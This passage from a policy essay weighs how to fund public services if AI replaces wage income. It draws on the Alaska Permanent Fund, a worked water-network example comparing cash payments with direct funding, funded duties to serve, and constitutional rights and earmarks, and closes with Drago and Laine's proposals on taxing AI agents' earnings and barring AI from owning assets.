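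Until 2018 the Alaska Permanent Fund paid for dividends but almost no public services. Then oil revenue fell short, and the state began withdrawing up to 5% of the fund's five-year average value each year and dividing the money between dividends and the state budget. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) reports $24.4 billion in dividends before the change and $26.4 billion for dividends and services since. The annual draw now supplies more than 60% of the revenue the state can spend freely.

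Every dollar paid as a dividend is therefore a dollar less for schools and roads. The 2026 dividend was $1,200 (White, 2026, *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*). With a little over 600,000 recipients, that comes to about $750 million, or less than a fifth of the draw. Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, calculates in *Who pays for increased school spending* (2026) that cutting them to give schools another $342.6 million would cost a household of four $2,200. That is 4.4% of a $50,000 income but 0.9% of a $250,000 income. An income tax could take less from the poorer household, but Alaska does not have one.

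School funding in Alaska still depends partly on luck. In September 2026 the state announced $115 million for schools from a surplus produced by the oil price (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

The fund may also be paying out too much. It needs to earn an average of 5% plus inflation to sustain the draw, and the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* found that it earned less than that over the first five years. One state senator has proposed a draw of 4.5%, which would reduce the money for dividends and services by about $400 million a year. Lawmakers introduced 15 bills related to the fund's managers in the 2026 session and passed none, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *September 2 2026 APFC Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Packet* (2026).

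Alaska shows that a public fund can grow large enough to replace much of a state's tax revenue. But a state that owns such a fund must still decide whether residents get cash or services, even when most of them still earn wages.

### Cash or pipes

The invented water network from earlier shows how much this choice can matter. Its fixed costs are $8 million a year, and each household adds $200. Suppose a government will spend $8 million a year to help the town's 10,000 households. It can send each household $800 in cash or give all the money to the utility. If everybody stays, the choice makes no difference, because each household pays $200 of its own money either way. The cash covers $800 of a $1,000 bill, while direct funding lowers the bill to $200.

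Suppose some households move away. They take their $800 with them, so the government spends $8 million in every row of the table.

| Households that stay | Bill with cash payments | Bill minus the $800 | Bill with direct funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| 8,000 | $1,200 | $400 | $200 |
| 5,000 | $1,800 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 3,000 | $2,867 | $2,067 | $200 |

Cash raises the bill for those who stay and gives people too much reason to leave. A household that moves avoids a $1,000 bill but saves the network only $200, so its neighbours have to cover the other $800. If moving costs the household the equivalent of $500 a year in inconvenience and higher expenses elsewhere, it gains $500 by leaving, while the town as a whole is $300 worse off. With direct funding, the household would save only $200 by leaving, so it would stay.

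Cash also leaves public goods such as outbreak control unfunded unless the council can tax the payments. If there are too few homes, landlords can capture the cash meant for rent by raising rents.

The case for cash is strongest when a network has few users left. Direct funding costs $2,667 per household when the network serves 3,000 households, and would cost $80,000 per household if it served 100. Households that receive a bill of $200 don't see this cost. Most of them would probably rather have the money, and a government could find out by offering them the choice. Cash also suits people with unusual needs. A family with its own well gains nothing from cheap piped water but may badly need a taxi to the hospital.

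Cash also bypasses officials who might waste it. Brazilian councils that received oil money achieved little with it. To keep a directly funded utility from overspending, the government would have to compare its costs with those of similar utilities and inspect its pipes.

A government could both fund the network while enough people want it and offer money to those who prefer to leave, perhaps for a home in a more compact town. If the last 3,000 households would each accept $20,000 to move, the total cost would be $60 million, less than eight years of the network's fixed costs. But if 50 households refused, the utility would have to keep the whole network running, force them to leave or bring them water by tanker.

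Free service for all 10,000 households would cost the government $10 million a year, and nobody would have a financial reason to fix a dripping tap. South Africa's policy avoids part of this problem by giving households 6,000 litres of water a month free and letting towns charge for the rest.

Weinzierl doubts that money alone would be enough for people who have lost their jobs. He suggests governments could instead subsidise jobs, including work that is now unpaid but that people find meaningful. This would give residents income to pay their bills, but it would do no more than cash to keep them in a shrinking town.

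### A duty to serve needs money behind it

Governments can also require a provider to serve everyone in its area, including people who cannot pay. If half of the invented town's households had no income, this duty would keep their water running, but the other half would owe $2,000 each unless somebody else contributed. The 1986 law that requires American hospitals to treat emergencies regardless of payment has the same weakness, because it provided no funding for these patients. A hospital that runs out of money can escape the duty by closing.

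The duty works better when the government pays the provider to carry it out. In the invented town, $5 million a year would cover the bills of the half who could not pay. A payment towards fixed costs, like the one for rural emergency hospitals, would also protect the service if people left.

The United States has combined a duty with funding for telephone service since the 1990s. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls into the Universal Service Fund, which supports service for poor households and in rural areas that are expensive to serve. As customers switched to services that the levy does not cover, the percentage rose from under 6% in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025. A duty to run buses or sewers would face the same problem if a levy on wages funded it. Ramzanali's list of taxes includes expanding the fund so that data-centre and cloud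 companies also contribute.

### Whether legal rights and earmarks help

Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. The evidence on similar existing rights is discouraging. Chilton and Versteeg (2017), in *Rights Without Resources*, compared many countries over time and found that governments did not spend noticeably more on education or health care after their constitutions made these a right. Some governments may have adopted such rights because they already intended to provide the services, so spending might have been expected to rise even if the rights had no effect. But a right could still change who receives a service without changing total spending.

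South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to sufficient water and adequate housing, as far as the state's resources allow. In 2000 the Constitutional Court ruled in favour of Irene Grootboom and her neighbours, who were living in shacks and tents on a sports field. It told the government to plan for people in desperate need but did not order it to build them homes, and Grootboom died in 2008 without receiving a house. In 2009 the court refused to order Johannesburg to double its free water allowance of 25 litres per person a day. But the city had become more generous to its poorest households during the case, so suing may have helped even though the residents lost.

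Courts can do more when they order a specific thing for a specific person. Brazilian judges often make the state supply medicines to patients who sue. These orders make the state spend substantial sums, but they favour people who can find a lawyer. A sewer can't be divided among individual claimants the way medicines can, and a judge who wanted to protect one would have to supervise years of repairs.

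*Earmarking* reserves money by law for a particular purpose, but it can fail because money is interchangeable. If a state earmarks $100 million of AI tax for water, the legislature can take $100 million of other money out of the water budget, leaving total water spending unchanged. Officials can also spend earmarked money badly, as Colombian towns seem to have done with oil royalties reserved for services such as schools and water.

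Alaska's constitution has protected the Permanent Fund's principal better than ordinary law has protected its dividends. The constitution forbids politicians to spend the principal, and they have left it alone. A statute set the dividend formula, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend still needs an annual appropriation, and legislators have usually paid less than the formula since then. A simple majority can also spend the fund's accumulated earnings, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report*. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment to merge the earnings with the principal, because dividends and services would both fall short if the earnings ran out.

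### Who would have to agree

Each proposal replaces a different payer, and someone has to be powerful enough to introduce it and keep it going.

| Proposal | Payer it replaces | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| National consumption tax | Government, which loses wage taxes | A legislature that can tax what owners spend and will share the money with poor towns |
| Tax on AI capital | Government | A state that AI companies cannot leave, deceive or control |
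| Token or robot tax | Employers, who no longer pay premiums and payroll taxes | A legislature that can resist AI companies' lobbying |
| Public fund | Government if it pays for services, residents if it pays dividends | A majority to create it and later majorities that do not spend it |
| Windfall clause | Whichever payer the company chooses to help | Willing owners, and courts that hold them to the promise |
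| Shares for every citizen | Residents, who lose their wages | A majority to hand them out and laws that protect small shareholders |
| Cash payments | Residents | Voters who can defend the payments every year |
| Direct funding or a funded duty to serve | Residents who cannot pay | A regulator that can inspect the network and a budget that lasts |
| Legal rights and earmarks | None, unless money follows | Courts that the government obeys |

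Revenue from a token tax would not bring back an employer's interest in healthy staff, because a company that pays the tax has no reason to care whether the clinic the tax funds is any good.

For now, voters seem willing to make AI companies pay. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Drago and Laine worry that a government that no longer needed its residents could later reverse any of these measures, so they want people to keep some economic power of their own.

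For the short run, Drago and Laine propose developing AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Later, everyone would have AI agents that act on their behalf and earn them an income, and the state would tax each person on it. Residents would then pay for services again, and the state would again gain when they prospered. But if anyone could run an equally good agent, competition would push its earnings down towards the cost of running it, and most of the income would go to whoever owned the computers. To address this, Drago and Laine would also spread computing power through cheap open-source models and hardware that people own themselves.

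They would also ban AI systems from owning assets, holding shares or sitting on company boards. The ban would rule out the AI entity in Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, at least legally. It would not stop a few human owners from reinvesting nearly everything, which would leave just as little consumption to tax.

Drago and Laine's plans for democracy include campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and AI tools that show which companies have lobbied for a bill. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because a president with AI could otherwise act long before anyone could stop him. They admit that institutions alone would not be a stable solution, since people could lose their economic power while the reforms were still under way. Tools that help workers would not protect them forever either, but could give voters more time. They expect the harm to be faster and more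 severe if a society realizes that full automation is happening and goes through it within a single election cycle.
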